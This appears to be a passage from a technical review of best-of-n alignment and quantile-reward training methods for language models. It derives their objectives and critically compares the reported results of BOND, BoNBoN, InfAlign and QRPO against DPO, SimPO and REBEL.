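Under the reference model, the quantile reward u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this to calculate two averages that depend only on n. Best-of-n responses have a mean quantile reward of n/(n + 1), which is also their *win rate*, the probability that a best-of-n response beats a single response from the reference model. The reverse KL divergence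 from the reference model is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) over best-of-n responses, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n because log u averages −1/n.

For n = 4 the factor is 4u³. The table compares it with conditioning on the top quarter of responses, which has the same maximum factor.

| | Best of 4 | Top quarter only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor at the 25th percentile | 0.06 | 0 |
| At the median | 0.5 | 0 |
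| At the 90th percentile | 2.9 | 4 |
| At the top | 4 | 4 |
| Mean quantile reward | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Reverse KL | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Forward KL | 1.61 | infinite |

Best-of-4 gives lower-ranked responses gradually less weight, whereas conditioning on a top group discards everything below a threshold. The gradual weighting achieves a higher reward for the same KL divergence. At a reverse KL of 0.64, a policy conditioned on the top 53 per cent of responses has a mean quantile reward of 0.74, while best-of-4 reaches 0.80, which is within a percentage point of the best possible. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n also guarantees a limit on how much more likely any response can become, in this case n times its original probability.

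Real responses are discrete, so the formulas are approximations. In the cheerful-sentence example, best-of-4 returns the dull sentence only when all four draws are dull, which has probability 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. It returns the cheerful sentence 75.6 per cent of the time and gibberish 0.4 per cent. The reverse KL is 0.45, less than the formula's 0.64. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns gibberish, so its KL levels off at 6.9, while the formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, rises without limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows the same levelling-off in numerical examples. Gui and colleagues expect the formula to be almost exact for long responses, each of which has a tiny probability.

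### How n takes the place of β

Suppose the reward in the KL-regularised objective is log u. The closed-form solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(log u/β), which equals u^(1/β), and divides by Z. This is the best-of-n distribution exactly when 1/β = n − 1, or

n = 1/β + 1

Choosing n therefore fixes the strength of the KL penalty. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1, best-of-4 to β = 1/3, best-of-11 to β = 0.1 and best-of-101 to β = 0.01. The partition function Z, which was too hard to compute with raw rewards, is now the average of u^(n−1) for u spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is 1/n for every prompt. Gui and colleagues also work out Z for the quantile reward without the logarithm. It is β(e^(1/β) − 1), a constant that QRPO used a year later.

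The logarithm puts most of the incentive at the bottom of the ranking. Moving a response from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises log u by 0.69, while moving one from the 80th to the 90th raises it by only 0.12. Training on log u therefore mainly teaches the policy to avoid bad responses. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this property, together with insensitivity to the reward's scale, makes the reward harder to exploit. They did not test the conjecture separately.

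With raw rewards, no single β makes the optimum resemble best-of-n on every prompt. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows, under strong assumptions, that the β needed for a given prompt is proportional to the spread of that prompt's rewards. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified model of language, that best-of-n and the raw-reward optimum become roughly the same policy as responses grow longer, provided n grows exponentially with their length.

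### Three ways to match the distribution

Training a policy towards π_BoN requires a divergence to minimise and a way to find u or do without it. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND and a version that needs less compute, J-BOND. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) presents a method developed by Amini, Vieira and colleagues at ETH Zürich. Gui and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed BoNBoN.

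In the table, "forward" and "reverse" describe divergences between the policy and the best-of-n distribution, which takes the place of the reference model.

| Method | How it estimates u | Divergence | Where it uses a policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOND | 16 reference samples per prompt | Forward and reverse | Reverse part |
| J-BOND | Comparison with 2 samples | Forward and reverse | Reverse part and extra KL penalty |
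| Variational best-of-n | 200 reference samples per prompt, drawn before training | Reverse | Throughout, with PPO |
| BoNBoN | No estimate | Forward, plus a contrastive loss | Nowhere |

Minimising the forward divergence is easy because it only requires training the policy to imitate best-of-n samples. Gui and colleagues found that this alone improved only marginally on the reference model, and Amini and colleagues found that it moved the policy too far from the reference model for the reward it gained.

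The reverse divergence depends on what the policy now writes, so reducing it takes a policy gradient. Sessa and colleagues show that the gradient has the familiar form: apart from a constant factor, each sample's log-probability rises in proportion to

log u − β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ), with β = 1/(n − 1)

This is KL-regularised reinforcement learning with log u as the reward. BOND uses a weighted sum of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. In a summarisation test with n = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences. Training on the forward divergence alone produced summaries with lower quantile rewards.

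A large n magnifies errors in the estimated quantile u, because the target depends on u^(n−1). If a response at the 95th percentile is mistakenly placed at the 97th, best-of-100 gives it about eight times the weight it should have. Sessa and colleagues therefore keep n small and repeat the process. The best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to the best of four from the original, and ten rounds give the best of 1,024. The KL given by the formula then rises by about log 2, or 0.69, per round after the first few. Developers don't have to choose a large n in advance, but they still have to decide when to stop.

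J-BOND follows this scheme with n = 2. Each step starts from an *anchor*, a slowly moving average of the policy's weights. For every prompt, J-BOND draws two responses from the anchor and one from the policy. For the forward part, the policy learns to imitate the better of the two anchor responses. For the reverse part, the policy's response gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. This value is calibrated so that a median response's average reward matches the log of its quantile. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, exactly log 0.5. The match is also close at the 10th percentile (−2.25 against −2.30), but the penalty for very bad responses is capped at 2.77.

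Amini and colleagues instead estimate u once, before training, using many samples. A larger n then needs no more samples, and the training loop takes as long as ordinary PPO. To choose the number of samples, they estimated the reward distribution for 5,000 prompts and tested whether each estimate differed from one based on 600 samples. With 200 samples, 0.06 per cent of prompts showed a significant difference, and with 250 none did. The test is lenient. Even with five samples, only 6 per cent of prompts showed a significant difference, although ordinary sampling variation can then place a median response anywhere from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The training results are more informative. Training with 32 samples, which took ten minutes to prepare on one GPU, gave rewards and win rates competitive with those from larger numbers.

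**Training without a policy gradient.** BoNBoN needs only the best and worst of n reference responses to each prompt, y_b and y_w. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-odds of y_b over y_w exceed the reference model's by (n − 1)(log u_b − log u_w). Averaged over samples, this gap is

c = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

or 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.2 for n = 8. The contrastive part of the loss is the squared distance from this number:

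( log( π(y_b | x)/π(y_w | x) ) − log( π_ref(y_b | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − c )²

BoNBoN's contrastive term is the loss of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO that trains the gap in likelihood between two responses towards a fixed size, which BoNBoN derives from n. A policy can also satisfy this loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls further, and in practice policies trained on this loss alone drifted to very long responses. BoNBoN adds imitation of the best response, y_b, to prevent this.

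Gui and colleagues present the best-of-n policy as the minimiser of both parts of the loss. This is only approximately true for the contrastive part, because the loss uses the average gap as the target for every pair, while the real gap varies between pairs. For n = 2, the minimiser of the contrastive part multiplies reference probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(2u). This factor rises from 0.31 at the bottom of the ranking to 2.31 at the top, while the best-of-2 factor rises from 0 to 2. The difference is modest, but the worst responses keep some probability that best-of-2 would remove.

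### Calibrating the reward and keeping PPO

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from Google researchers, separates the ranking step from the choice of algorithm. It first *calibrates* the reward by replacing each score with its quantile reward, counting a tie as half a win. It estimates these quantiles before training, from 100 reference responses per prompt. With that many responses, a standard statistical bound guarantees, with 95 per cent probability for a given prompt, that no estimated quantile is off by more than 0.14. The method then applies a function to the quantile reward u and runs ordinary PPO on the result.

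The optimal policy depends on which function of the quantile u is used as the reward. With log u, it is the best-of-n distribution. With u itself, it is the policy that IPO targets, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β). Balashankar and colleagues add a third choice for models whose users draw several responses and keep the best. The weaker responses then hardly matter, so the reward should rise steeply near the top quantiles, and e^(10u) comes close to the best achievable result for users who keep the best of four. An attacker who tries many times to elicit a harmful answer keeps the worst response, so the reward should instead penalize the lowest quantiles steeply, as −e^(−10u) does.

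### Results against PPO-style and DPO-style training

All four papers report gains over their baselines, though mostly as curves, with few figures in print.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. They ran REINFORCE at four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1, and J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than any of the four runs. They did not test PPO or DPO, but cited earlier findings that REINFORCE outperforms PPO. They also measured reward with the same reward model they used in training. Google nevertheless used J-BOND in production to fine-tune the Gemma 1.1 models and several related models.

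Amini and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, running each method 32 or 33 times at different strengths of regularisation. They counted the runs on the *Pareto front*, meaning those that no other run beat on both score and KL.

| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
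| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Sampling the best of n directly did better than any trained policy. DPO and PPO rank in opposite order in the two columns, plausibly because PPO trains on the size of the reward and DPO only on its order. Among the trained policies, variational best-of-n leads in both columns, but a share of the front does not measure the size of that lead, because a run that is barely ahead counts as much as one far ahead.

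The second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, used a larger reward model for scoring than for training. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, where the output is less random, but win rates were comparable at 0.75 and 1. However, the two methods may not have been equally regularised. The paper sets n = 100 for its own method and gives β = 0.05 as the equivalent for PPO, but under its formula n = 100 corresponds to β = 0.01, and β = 0.05 to n = 21. Even the corrected pairing would hold only for a log-quantile reward, and PPO was trained on raw scores. Some of variational best-of-n's lead could therefore come from weaker regularisation.

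Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN against DPO and IPO on summarisation and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In their example dialogue responses, the models beat the reference model about 85 per cent of the time, close to the 89 per cent that best-of-8 reaches in theory. DPO and IPO needed settings that nearly doubled the average response length to win as often as BoNBoN. Some of BoNBoN's advantage comes from its data, since the best and worst of eight fresh samples made better training pairs than the original dataset. But BoNBoN also beat DPO and IPO when they were trained on those same samples. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model to rank the training samples and judge the results, and they did not include a PPO baseline.

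BoNBoN performed poorly in Amini and colleagues' tests, which counts against this result. On summaries, too, it kept up with the other methods only at low temperatures. Each team was comparing its own method with a competing one, and they used different tasks, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Balashankar and colleagues provide the cleanest test of ranking, because they ran PPO on the same reward model with and without calibration. They also compared BOND, BoNBoN and IPO. The policies were versions of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was a larger PaLM 2 model that agrees with human preferences 76 to 78 per cent of the time. PPO on the plain quantile reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best of them on summaries. This is good evidence for ranking, but a win rate is an average quantile reward, so PPO on the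 quantile reward, unlike PPO on raw scores, was trained on nearly the quantity that the test measured.

When users keep the best of four responses, the reward e^(10u) raised the win rate over the best baseline by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summaries. Both models draw four responses in that test, so these gains are weak evidence about a model that answers once. The 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison with GRPO, which performed about as well but has to draw new comparison samples throughout training.

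*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a limit that applies to all these methods. In the proof, a reward model gives the same top score to a region of responses, only some of which are good. No algorithm can tell these responses apart by score, so for any algorithm one can construct a case in which the good responses are the ones it picks least. The policy then loses a large amount of true reward, even though the reward model's measured errors stay small. Converting scores to quantiles does not help, because responses with equal scores also have equal ranks.

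## QRPO: regression on the quantile reward, 2025

BOND, variational best-of-n and InfAlign all train with a policy gradient, so they have to keep sampling from the policy. BoNBoN avoids this but needs a pair of responses to each prompt. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) needs neither, because it trains on individual scored responses from any source. Matrenok and colleagues at EPFL published it at NeurIPS 2025.

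### Single scores without fresh samples

Matrenok and colleagues divide existing methods into two families. *Policy improvement* methods, such as PPO and GRPO, accept any reward but must sample before each gradient step, so a text-generation system must run alongside the training system. *Policy fitting* methods, such as DPO, train the policy to match the closed-form optimum. The formula for that optimum holds for any response, whatever its source, so these methods can train on an existing dataset. But they need two responses to cancel the partition function Z, even when the reward is naturally one number per response.

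Rearranging the formula shows what a method for single responses has to fit:

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) )

If Z were known, one could compute the left side for a scored response, replace π_opt with the current policy on the right, and train the policy to reduce the squared difference. Three earlier methods had to work around Z, and each workaround had a drawback.

REBEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, subtracts the equation for one response from that for another, which cancels Z. The policy then learns to match the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards. Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward difference, but it still needs two responses, and the difference does not show whether both are good or both are bad.

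Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains on single responses and learns the missing term, β log Z(x). In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) train a second network, V(x), to predict this term while the policy trains on the squared error. They prove that the correct policy and the correct V together minimise this loss, and that this solution is unique if the data cover every response the reference model can write. On UltraFeedback, with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO clearly outperformed KTO. Its drawback is that it requires a second network, whose errors carry over into the policy.

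KTO has no such network. It compares each response with a reference point shared by the whole batch, which Richemond and colleagues interpret as assuming that Z is the same for every prompt. This assumption is false for raw rewards, because Z is larger for prompts whose responses score higher. QRPO changes the reward so that the assumption becomes true.

### Deriving the loss

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and responses with the same reward contribute the same exponential. One can therefore group them by reward:

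Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r | x) · exp(r/β)

Here P_ref(r | x) is the probability that a response from the reference model earns reward r. Z is now an average over rewards instead of texts, of a kind called the *moment generating function* of the reward distribution. This function has a known formula for the common distributions, so for those Z can be computed without summing over texts.

The distribution of raw rewards differs from prompt to prompt, and nobody knows it exactly. The quantile reward u, however, is always uniform between 0 and 1, since 30 per cent of the reference model's responses fall in its bottom 30 per cent, and likewise for any other share. Averaging exp(u/β) over that range gives

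Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

for every prompt. This is the constant that Gui and colleagues had already worked out, though they used the policy it belongs to only as a benchmark for best-of-n and did not train towards it. Matrenok and colleagues put the constant into the squared error, and the result is the QRPO loss:

L = E[ ( u − β log Z − β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) )² ]

The QRPO code replaces log Z with log β + 1/β because exp(1/β) overflows when β is small. At β = 0.1 the replacement makes no visible difference. At β = 1 it would raise β log Z from 0.54 to 1. Because the quantile reward u never exceeds 1, training would then lower the probability of nearly every response.

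The offline version of the algorithm has two phases:

1. **Prepare.** For each training response, record its reward and its log-probability under the reference model. For each prompt, sample n further responses from the reference model and record their rewards. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20.
2. **Train.** Estimate u for each training response as the share of the n recorded rewards that are no higher than its own, then minimise L by ordinary gradient descent.

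After the first phase, neither the reward model nor the reference model has to run again. The n sampled responses can also serve as training data. In that case, the count should exclude the response being ranked, or the estimate will be slightly high. For example, a median response among six would get 0.58 on average instead of the correct 0.5.

The derivation assumes that rewards are continuous, so its constant is wrong for the cheerful-sentence example, which has only three possible responses. At β = 0.1 the constant is 2,203, while the true Z for that prompt is about 7,300. Training with the constant would push the probability of the cheerful sentence towards 9.9 times its reference value of 0.299, which is nearly 3 and so impossible for a probability. A reward model's scores for long responses are close to continuous, but rewards with only two values, right and wrong, need a different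 calculation.

### An example at β = 0.1

At this setting, β log Z is 0.77, so a response with quantile reward u has a target of u − 0.77. Its error is zero when its log-ratio equals that target divided by β.

| Quantile reward | Target | Final log-ratio | Final probability, relative to the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 10 times |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.30 | 3.7 times |
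| 0.75 | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.82 times |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | −2.70 | 0.07 times |
| 0.25 | −0.52 | −5.20 | 0.006 times |

These factors apply to whole responses, and the change to any one token is small. In a 200-token response, multiplying the response's probability by 10 raises the typical token's probability by 1.2 per cent.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0. The update to a response is proportional to the difference between its target and β times its current log-ratio. At first, the top response gets an upward push of 0.23 and the median response a downward push of 0.27. The pushes shrink as the log-ratios approach their final values, and reverse if a log-ratio overshoots. DPO's loss has no stopping point for a single pair, since it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-ratios widens.

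QRPO can raise the probabilities of two good responses to the same prompt, whereas DPO has to treat one as preferred and the other as rejected. If their quantile rewards are 0.90 and 0.95, QRPO trains the model towards giving them 3.7 and 6.1 times their reference probabilities.

### The threshold

At the start of training, a response gains probability only if its quantile reward exceeds β log Z, a threshold that rises as β falls.

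| β | Threshold | Reference samples above it | Factor for the top response | Reverse KL of the optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 5% | 100 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 1% | 1,000 | 5.9 |

The last column uses a formula from Gui and colleagues. For small β, its values are close to log(1/β) − 1. The largest factor by which the optimal policy multiplies any response's probability is close to 1/β, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with K = 1/β.

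The threshold explains why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses during training, which had puzzled its users. Matrenok and colleagues trained QRPO on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile reward of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1 the preferred responses became more likely, after a brief dip, and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. This fits the theory, since 0.91 is above the threshold for β = 0.1, which is 0.77, but below the one for β = 0.01, which is 0.954. When the training responses came from the reference model, their average probability fell at every β tested, from 0.0001 to 0.1, as expected given their average quantile reward of 0.5.

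If training lowers the probability of nearly all the responses in the training data, that probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which. Even so, Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where only the top 0.2 per cent of reference samples are above the threshold. They think that lowering the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones teaches the model to favour still better responses that it wasn't trained on. But they also report that at small β the model improved quickly at first and later got sharply worse. They therefore advise against such small values for a general-purpose model, where damage to skills outside the training data could go unnoticed.

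This weakens one of their arguments against DPO, which is that pairwise losses can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and let it shift towards unfamiliar text, whereas fixed targets direct it to high-reward responses. Fixed targets do this only if the data contain responses above the threshold. At β = 0.001, few datasets will contain many such responses, and QRPO, like DPO, then depends on generalisation.

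### How noisy the target is

QRPO replaces an estimate of Z with an estimate of u. To show why this is a good trade, Matrenok and colleagues calculate the error from estimating Z by sampling. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the relative error of an estimate from n samples is

√( ( exp(σ²/β²) − 1 ) / n )

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the error is as large as Z until n reaches e¹⁰⁰. The paper's figure of about 10⁴⁰ samples comes from this, although e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 10⁴³.

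The standard error of a quantile reward estimated from n reference responses is √(u(1 − u)/n), where u is the true quantile reward. It is at most 0.5/√n. With ten reference responses, it is 0.16 for a median response and 0.07 for one at the 95th percentile.

These two calculations use the same β, but that β moves the optimal policy much further from the reference model with raw rewards than with quantile rewards. For normally distributed raw rewards, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference model's and a reverse KL divergence of 50, which no training run would aim for. QRPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1 has a divergence of 1.3. Raw normal rewards would reach that divergence at β = 0.62, where ten samples give log Z with a typical error of just under 1. The error in QRPO's log-ratio is the error in u divided by β, which is 1.6 for a median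 response and 0.7 at the 95th percentile. The two methods therefore have about equal noise when they aim for the same distance from the reference model, so the astronomical figure is a poor guide to how they would compare in practice.

The quantile reward still has other advantages. Finding the matching β for raw rewards requires knowing the spread of rewards, which varies between prompts, and real reward distributions may have longer upper tails than the normal distribution. An estimated quantile is also correct on average, and a model trained on squared error learns the average of noisy targets, so errors can cancel out over many prompts. The logarithm of an estimated Z is too low on average, and using more prompts does not correct this bias.

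Dividing by β still magnifies errors in the estimated quantile. At β = 0.01, placing a response at the 97th percentile when it belongs at the 95th makes its target probability 7.4 times what it should be, which is close to the effect of the same mistake in best-of-100.

The number of reference responses QRPO needs depends on where the training responses rank. A response that beats 99 per cent of the reference model's output will almost always beat a single sample, giving the estimate u = 1. For a median response, a single sample gives an estimate of 0 or 1 with equal probability. This explains why Matrenok and colleagues report that one to three reference responses are enough for a high-quality dataset written by a stronger model, while training on the reference model's own responses benefits from more.

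### Several rounds of training

A developer can also train in rounds, using each trained policy as the reference model for the next. Matrenok and colleagues recommend this as a safer way to move far from the starting model, because each round can use a large β and fresh samples from the latest policy. They prove that N rounds at β have the same optimum as a single round at β/N. Each round multiplies its reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so N rounds multiply the starting model's probabilities by exp(Nr/β).

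The proof requires the reward function to stay the same in every round, but QRPO's reward function changes if the ranks come from each new reference model. After an ideal first round at β = 0.1, a response at the 90th percentile of the original model falls to the 37th percentile of the new policy, because most of the new policy's responses are better. After two rounds, this response would be 2.7 times as likely as it was originally if the reward were held fixed, but only 0.07 times as likely with new ranks.

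Each round with new ranks multiplies the top response's probability by about 1/β. Three rounds at β = 0.1 make it 1,000 times as likely, whereas the single round at β = 0.033 that the proof treats as equivalent would make it 30 times as likely. In general, the largest factor after N rounds is about (1/β)^N, not N/β as the proof would suggest. The reverse KL after two rounds at β = 0.1 is 3.5 instead of 2.0, close to the 3.6 of a single round at β = 0.01. Repeated conditioning and repeated best-of-2 compound in the same way. To limit the increase to a factor of 30 over three re-ranked rounds, a developer would need β of about 0.34 in each.

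Keeping the original ranks would meet the proof's assumptions but cause two other problems. The policy soon beats every stored reference response, after which all its responses have a quantile reward of 1 and the ranks no longer distinguish between them. Z also changes, because the original ranks are not uniform under the new reference model. One could calculate the new Z if the first round had reached its exact optimum, but real training stops short of it. Matrenok and colleagues mention the loss of information as a limitation and propose updating the reference model to fix it. Their practical argument for fresh samples still holds with new ranks, but the β/N rule does not.

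### Reshaping the quantile reward

Ranking gives every prompt evenly spaced rewards, which may not suit every task. QRPO can therefore apply a further function f to the quantile reward. Z remains a single number for all prompts:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt

If the integral has no closed form, a computer can evaluate it numerically once before training. The function f should increase with t so that better responses keep higher rewards. The integral must also be finite, which is guaranteed if f is bounded above.

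| f(t) | Z | β that acts like 0.1 with f(t) = t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t | β( e^(1/β) − 1 ) | 0.1 |
| √t | 2β[ β + (1 − β) e^(1/β) ] | 0.05 |
| t² | found numerically | 0.2 |
| log t | β/(β + 1) | 0.1 |
| Inverse of the normal distribution function | exp( 1/(2β²) ) | none |

The last column follows from a rule in the paper. At small β, the optimal policy puts nearly all of its probability on the highest ranks, so the slope of f at t = 1 determines how strongly the policy separates them. The slope of t² there is 2, so β has to double to compensate.

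The inverse normal function turns the evenly spaced ranks back into a bell curve with a long upper tail. Its slope at t = 1 is infinite, and at β = 0.1 the optimum is again at a KL divergence of 50. None of these functions restores the actual gaps between a prompt's rewards, since each function gives every prompt the same new reward distribution.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that, after β has been rescaled, all smooth functions with a finite value and a positive slope at t = 1 lead to nearly the same optimal policy when β is small. The KL divergence between two such optima shrinks in proportion to β², which is a stronger result than the paper's claim that it shrinks in proportion to β. The leading term in the paper's proof cancels, since otherwise swapping the two functions would make the KL divergence negative, which is impossible. The optimum for log t is best-of-n, and at β = 0.1 the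 divergence from QRPO's optimum to best-of-11 is only 0.04.

The choice can still matter during training, because a policy rarely reaches its optimum. In preliminary experiments, log t did slightly worse than plain t. Log t is also difficult to use in practice, because a response scoring below all the reference samples has an estimated quantile reward of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. With a single reference sample, this would happen to half of all responses drawn from the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues leave a proper comparison of the functions to future work.

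### Training on the policy's own samples

QRPO can also use online data. Each gradient step then changes the policy's weights in the direction

2β · E[ ( u − β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) − β log Z ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in weights that raises the response's log-probability fastest. If the responses come from the current policy, this is a policy gradient. The first two terms in the inner brackets are a reward minus a KL penalty, the same combination that Ziegler and colleagues gave PPO, and β log Z is the baseline. The formula treats the sampled responses as fixed data, even though a change in the policy changes what it will write next. Matrenok and colleagues do this on purpose. Otherwise the policy could reduce its error by writing only responses whose targets are easy to match.

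QRPO's baseline at β = 0.1 is 0.77 for every prompt throughout training, whereas the baselines of PPO and GRPO follow the policy's current performance. The value 0.77 is the optimal policy's average reward after the penalty (a mean quantile reward of 0.90 minus 0.1 × 1.30). The baseline is therefore accurate at the end of training but much too high at the start, when the policy's average is 0.5.

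A wrong baseline does not bias the policy when training uses the policy's own samples. It pushes every response up or down by the same amount, and since the probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel on average and add only noise. Richemond and colleagues point out that this cancellation fails when the responses come from anywhere else, so a wrong baseline then biases the policy. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the baseline multiplies or divides every response's target probability by 2.7. The squared log-ratio in the loss also has the same gradient as the reverse KL penalty only on the policy's own samples.

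Knowing Z exactly therefore helps most when training on existing datasets or on responses from the reference model. In online training, QRPO becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method with a KL penalty and the quantile reward, much like InfAlign without PPO's clipping and value model. Any advantage over GRPO in online training would have to come from the ranking or the baseline. Matrenok and colleagues trained only on fixed datasets, so they did not test whether QRPO has such an advantage.

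## QRPO tested against DPO, SimPO and REBEL, 2025

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three other methods that can train on a fixed dataset. DPO learns which of two responses is better, and REBEL learns from the difference between their rewards. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), published by Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, trains on preference pairs like DPO but needs no reference model. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives its score for a response as

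(β/|y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the response's length in tokens. Dividing by the length gives long and short responses comparable scores. SimPO also has a target margin, by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. Its β only scales the score, since it has no KL penalty.

### How the comparison worked

The experiments started from two instruction-following models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama from the Tülu 3 project and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. They used two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts, with responses from a model stronger than either starting model. UltraFeedback has about 61,000, with responses of mixed quality from many models. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. QRPO and REBEL trained on these scores, while DPO and SimPO generally used them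 only to decide which response in a pair was better.

The hyperparameter search used the same number of runs for each algorithm, 225. The training responses came from the dataset, from the best and worst of six that the starting model wrote, or from a random two of those six. The team trained on each kind with and without first doing supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which gives six settings. Trying three learning rates and three values of β in each setting takes 54 runs for each model and dataset, or 216 for the four combinations tested. The other nine runs were on programming problems. QRPO treated the two responses in a pair separately but trained on the same number of responses as the other algorithms.

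The team saved five checkpoints from each run. They used half of each dataset's test prompts to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to report results. They first shortlisted checkpoints by reward, then by a *length-controlled* reward. To calculate this, they fitted a straight line to each model's rewards against response length, then used the line to estimate and subtract the part of the reward due to length.

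The paper reports means and standard deviations over three seeds, but these come from sampling three times from the same trained model, because repeating the training was too expensive. The error bars therefore leave out variation between training runs, which could be larger than some of the differences between methods.

### Chat results

In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 questions, and a judge compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Each cell below gives that rate first and the plain win rate second, in per cent.

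| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
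| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

QRPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in three columns and tied for first in the fourth. Its largest lead was with Llama on UltraFeedback, where it scored 49.8 per cent against 47.0 for SimPO and 39.4 for DPO. With Mistral it had little or no advantage. DPO had a higher plain win rate than QRPO on both datasets, as did SimPO on Magpie-Air.

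The printed standard errors are at most 0.4 points for the length-controlled rates but mostly between 1.4 and 1.8 for the plain rates. Both use the same 805 questions, so the smaller errors probably understate the uncertainty. QRPO's 0.4-point lead over SimPO with Mistral on Magpie-Air is best read as a tie.

The ArmoRM scores on the test prompts are less favourable to QRPO. Each cell gives the plain reward followed by the length-controlled reward.

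| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.1943 / 0.1904 | 0.1491 / 0.1493 | 0.1901 / 0.1898 | 0.1480 / 0.1465 |
| SimPO | 0.1976 / 0.1975 | 0.1539 / 0.1535 | 0.1884 / 0.1879 | 0.1472 / 0.1478 |
| REBEL | 0.1937 / 0.1889 | 0.1487 / 0.1488 | 0.1864 / 0.1884 | 0.1457 / 0.1466 |
| QRPO | 0.1972 / 0.2005 | 0.1504 / 0.1556 | 0.1886 / 0.1893 | 0.1469 / 0.1470 |

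SimPO had the highest plain reward with Llama and DPO had the highest with Mistral, though SimPO's lead over QRPO on Magpie-Air was tiny. The paper's claim that QRPO consistently obtains the best rewards is true only for Llama, and only after the length correction.

With Llama on UltraFeedback, that correction raised QRPO's score from 0.1504 to 0.1556, although one would expect it to lower the score of a model that writes long responses. The most likely reason is that the model wrote longer responses than the reference model, and its longest ones tended to score worst. In that case, the fitted line sloped downwards and the correction added reward for the extra length. If those responses scored badly because they rambled, the correction offset a deserved penalty.

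The correction also affected which model the team chose. Selection on the plain reward alone would have picked a different QRPO model for Llama on UltraFeedback, with a length-controlled reward of 0.1514, below SimPO's 0.1535. The team ran AlpacaEval only on the chosen models, so we can't tell whether QRPO would have kept its largest lead with that other model.

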